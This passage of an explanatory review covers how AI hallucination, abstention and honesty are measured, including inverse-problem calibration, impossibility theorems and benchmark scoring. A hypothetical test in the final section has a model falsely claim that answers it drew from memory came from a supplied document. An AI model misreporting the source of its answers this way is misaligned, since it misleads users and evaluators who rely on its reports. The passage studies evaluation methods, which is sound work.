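Preference ratings are as risky for text as they are for MRI. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A study that measured only reader preference could therefore reward confabulation.

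### Language-model probabilities as an inverse problem

A companion paper, Dixon's *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), translates the imaging mathematics most closely. So far the language model has corresponded to the reconstruction software, but in this paper it corresponds to the scanner. The unknown is the probability of each possible state of the world given the evidence, and the measurements are the probabilities that the model assigns to phrases.

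In the paper's example, a hospital has to decide how urgently to treat a patient. An independent statistical model puts the probability that the patient needs urgent care at 0.60, routine care at 0.30 and insufficient information at 0.10. Two prompts with the same evidence give these phrase probabilities:

| Phrase | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent review" | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| "Immediate escalation" | 0.17 | 0.35 |
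| "Routine follow-up" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Insufficient information" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most likely phrase is different for Prompt A, but the first two phrases mean the same thing, and their probabilities add up to 0.55 in both columns. This grouped result is stable, but the correct value is 0.60. To estimate the correct value from the grouped result, the evaluator needs many cases in which the correct probabilities are known. In MRI, the forward model comes from physics. For a language model, the evaluator has to learn the relationship from examples, and it may not hold for another prompt or model.

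Three of the imaging quantities then have exact counterparts:

- **Null space.** Suppose the phrase probabilities are the same whether the chance that a patient needs urgent care is 69% or 31%. No calculation can then tell which is right, however often the evaluator repeats the question.
- **Stability.** Suppose the phrase probabilities barely respond to the patient's condition. Near even odds, a rise in the urgent phrases from 0.50 to 0.51 could then mean that the chance of needing urgent care is 69%, instead of the 51% that a responsive model would indicate. On the log-odds scale, this is a 20-fold amplification.
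- **Feasible-set diameter.** Suppose a service reports probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four possible states and withholds the rest. The missing 0.20 could all belong to the third state or all to the fourth. Adding up the differences between these two extremes gives a diameter of 0.40. Treating the missing values as zero would hide this uncertainty.

The word "honest" in the paper's title is a statistical term. A method is honest if its range of answers contains the correct one at least as often as its stated rate, such as 95% of the time, under every process that the stated assumptions allow. In simulations with 81 combinations of settings, the ranges contained the correct value at least 99% of the time. Honesty in this sense does not show whether a language model states what it believes.

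Dixon also tested the approach on the two OpenAI models, using 520 artificial market scenarios with known correct probabilities. The software learned the correction from 240 scenarios and was tested on 100 others. The average error, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, fell from 0.190 to 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.151 to 0.037 for GPT-4o mini. Ranges designed to contain the correct probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94 and 90 of the 100 test scenarios, respectively.

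In one scenario, the evidence gave a 94% probability that the market was in a favourable state, but GPT-4.1-mini assigned that state only 2.6%. The correction raised this to 81%, so the model's output contained useful information that its raw answer did not convey. But a user who read only the raw answer would have been misled, so an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves in use should score that answer.

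The method requires a fixed list of states, access to the model's probabilities, and a set of cases with known answers. Few ordinary questions meet these conditions. The tests also covered only two small, older models and one artificial task.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

Adcock and Hansen, who co-wrote *The troublesome kernel*, later applied related mathematics to AI systems that answer questions. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) defines consistent reasoning as giving correct answers to every wording of the same problem. It proves that for some simple problems, a system that accepts every wording and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. The paradox is that if each problem has only one permitted wording, some system can answer all of them correctly.

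In one of their examples, two chemotherapy treatments can deliver a drug at different rates, and the task is to give the full dose in the shortest total time. If one treatment delivers a tenth of the dose per second and the other delivers half, the answer is to use only the faster one for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose between them takes the same time, so all are correct.

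Software can compare the two treatments' rates exactly if the question gives them as ordinary fractions. The difficulty arises when the question instead gives each rate as a computer program that prints its digits. Suppose both programs begin with 0.5000. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at a later digit, in which case only one treatment is right. A system that always answers has to stop reading at some point, so someone who knows its code can write a program whose digits after that point make the answer wrong. Like an incomplete scan, the digits read so far leave several possibilities open.

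A separate checker doesn't solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting these errors is strictly harder than solving the original problems. Even a checker that uses randomness can't be right with probability above one half on every input. For some correct answers, no AI can give a logically correct explanation.

The remedy is a system that takes a question and a time limit, and returns either a correct answer with a valid explanation or "I don't know". For the chemotherapy problem, it could compare the two rates digit by digit until it finds a difference or time runs out. If the rates are 0.5000001 and 0.5, a long enough limit would produce an answer. If they are equal, the system will always reply "I don't know", even though any division of the dose would have been correct.

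These are worst-case results and do not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong. Guaranteeing a failure can require a question slightly longer than the system's program, by up to 3,300 characters in the programming language MATLAB. For a large language model, such a question could fill many gigabytes. The researchers point out that systems may also fail on shorter questions, and they show errors by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced on problems of this type. But those errors could have ordinary causes, so they do not confirm that the paradox produced them.

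A system can make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate that approaches zero, for example if it fails only on the 10th, 100th and 1,000th questions, and so on. Similarly, a checker that cannot beat 50% accuracy on every possible input could still be right on 95% of the questions people ask.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) accepts the theorem but does not apply it directly to current language models, because they do not reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires. The paper also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" function from practical abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold can let through confident errors, including the self-consistent ones that Tan and colleagues studied, whereas the system in the theorem never gives a wrong answer.

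Ravikumar argues that benchmarks should score correct answers, errors and abstentions separately. When Ravikumar subtracts a point for each error on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o falls from second to sixth among eight older models, and all eight score below a system that never answers. This supports Kalai and colleagues' case for penalising errors. Ravikumar also calls such reform necessary to close the gap that the theorem identifies, but this does not follow, because the theorem concerns what programs can compute, not what benchmarks reward. The proposal is also limited to short answers. A long answer can be right in one paragraph and unsupported in the next, so a single mark for abstaining would not fit it.

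A program that always abstains is never wrong, but it also never answers a question. Imamura gives a separate theorem on the limits of abstaining, which applies to formal systems rich enough to express basic arithmetic. No program can correctly answer "yes" to every provable statement in such a system and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. It must sometimes be wrong or abstain on a question that has a provable answer. Imamura notes that this result does not estimate error rates in practice either.

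*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". The theorems therefore support measuring abstention, but evaluators still have to test whether a model abstains in the right cases.

### A combined test

This example uses invented figures to show how several of these measures fit together. An evaluator chooses 100 questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly without a document. For each question, the evaluator replaces the correct answer in a document with a false one and tells the model to answer only from that document. After each response, the evaluator asks the model where its answer came from.

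| Response | Number | Agrees with the document | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the document | 60 | Yes | No |
| Reverts to memory | 25 | No | Yes |
| Abstains | 10 | No answer | No answer |
| Other error | 5 | No | No |

Memory overrode the document on 25% of the questions, and this share measures the prior's influence. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 34%. The memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues, which counts only the first two rows, would be 25/85, or 29%. Memory may also have caused some of the abstentions by making the model doubt the document, so 25% could understate the prior's influence.

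None of this measures honesty. The 25 answers from memory are the only true ones in the test, so accuracy is also 25%, and a model that relied more on memory would score higher on accuracy. Semantic entropy would not help either, because it would be zero if the model gave the same remembered answer every time.

The result relevant to honesty comes from the follow-up question, where the model falsely states in 20 of the 25 cases (80%) that its remembered answer came from the document. The answer itself is true. With only 25 cases, the confidence interval is wide, from about 61% to 91%.

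A false claim about the source could still be a sincere mistake. To check, the evaluator opens a fresh copy of each of the 20 conversations, from before the model answered, and asks only what answer the document gives. Suppose the model reports the altered answer in 12 cases and the original one in 8. In the 8 cases, its false claim was probably a mistake caused by misreading the document. In the 12, it could read the document correctly but still credited it with a different answer. MASK is designed to detect this kind of contradiction between belief and statement. Even in these cases, the false claim could be a confabulated explanation of the kind that Hopkins and colleagues described.

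The evaluator should also check the 60 answers that did follow the document. If the model credits the document for 48 of them, the rate is 80%, the same as for the answers from memory, so the model's stated source would not help anyone tell where an answer came from. This would suggest that the model credits the document out of habit. That habit can mislead users, but it is weaker evidence of dishonesty than crediting the document mainly when the model has ignored it.
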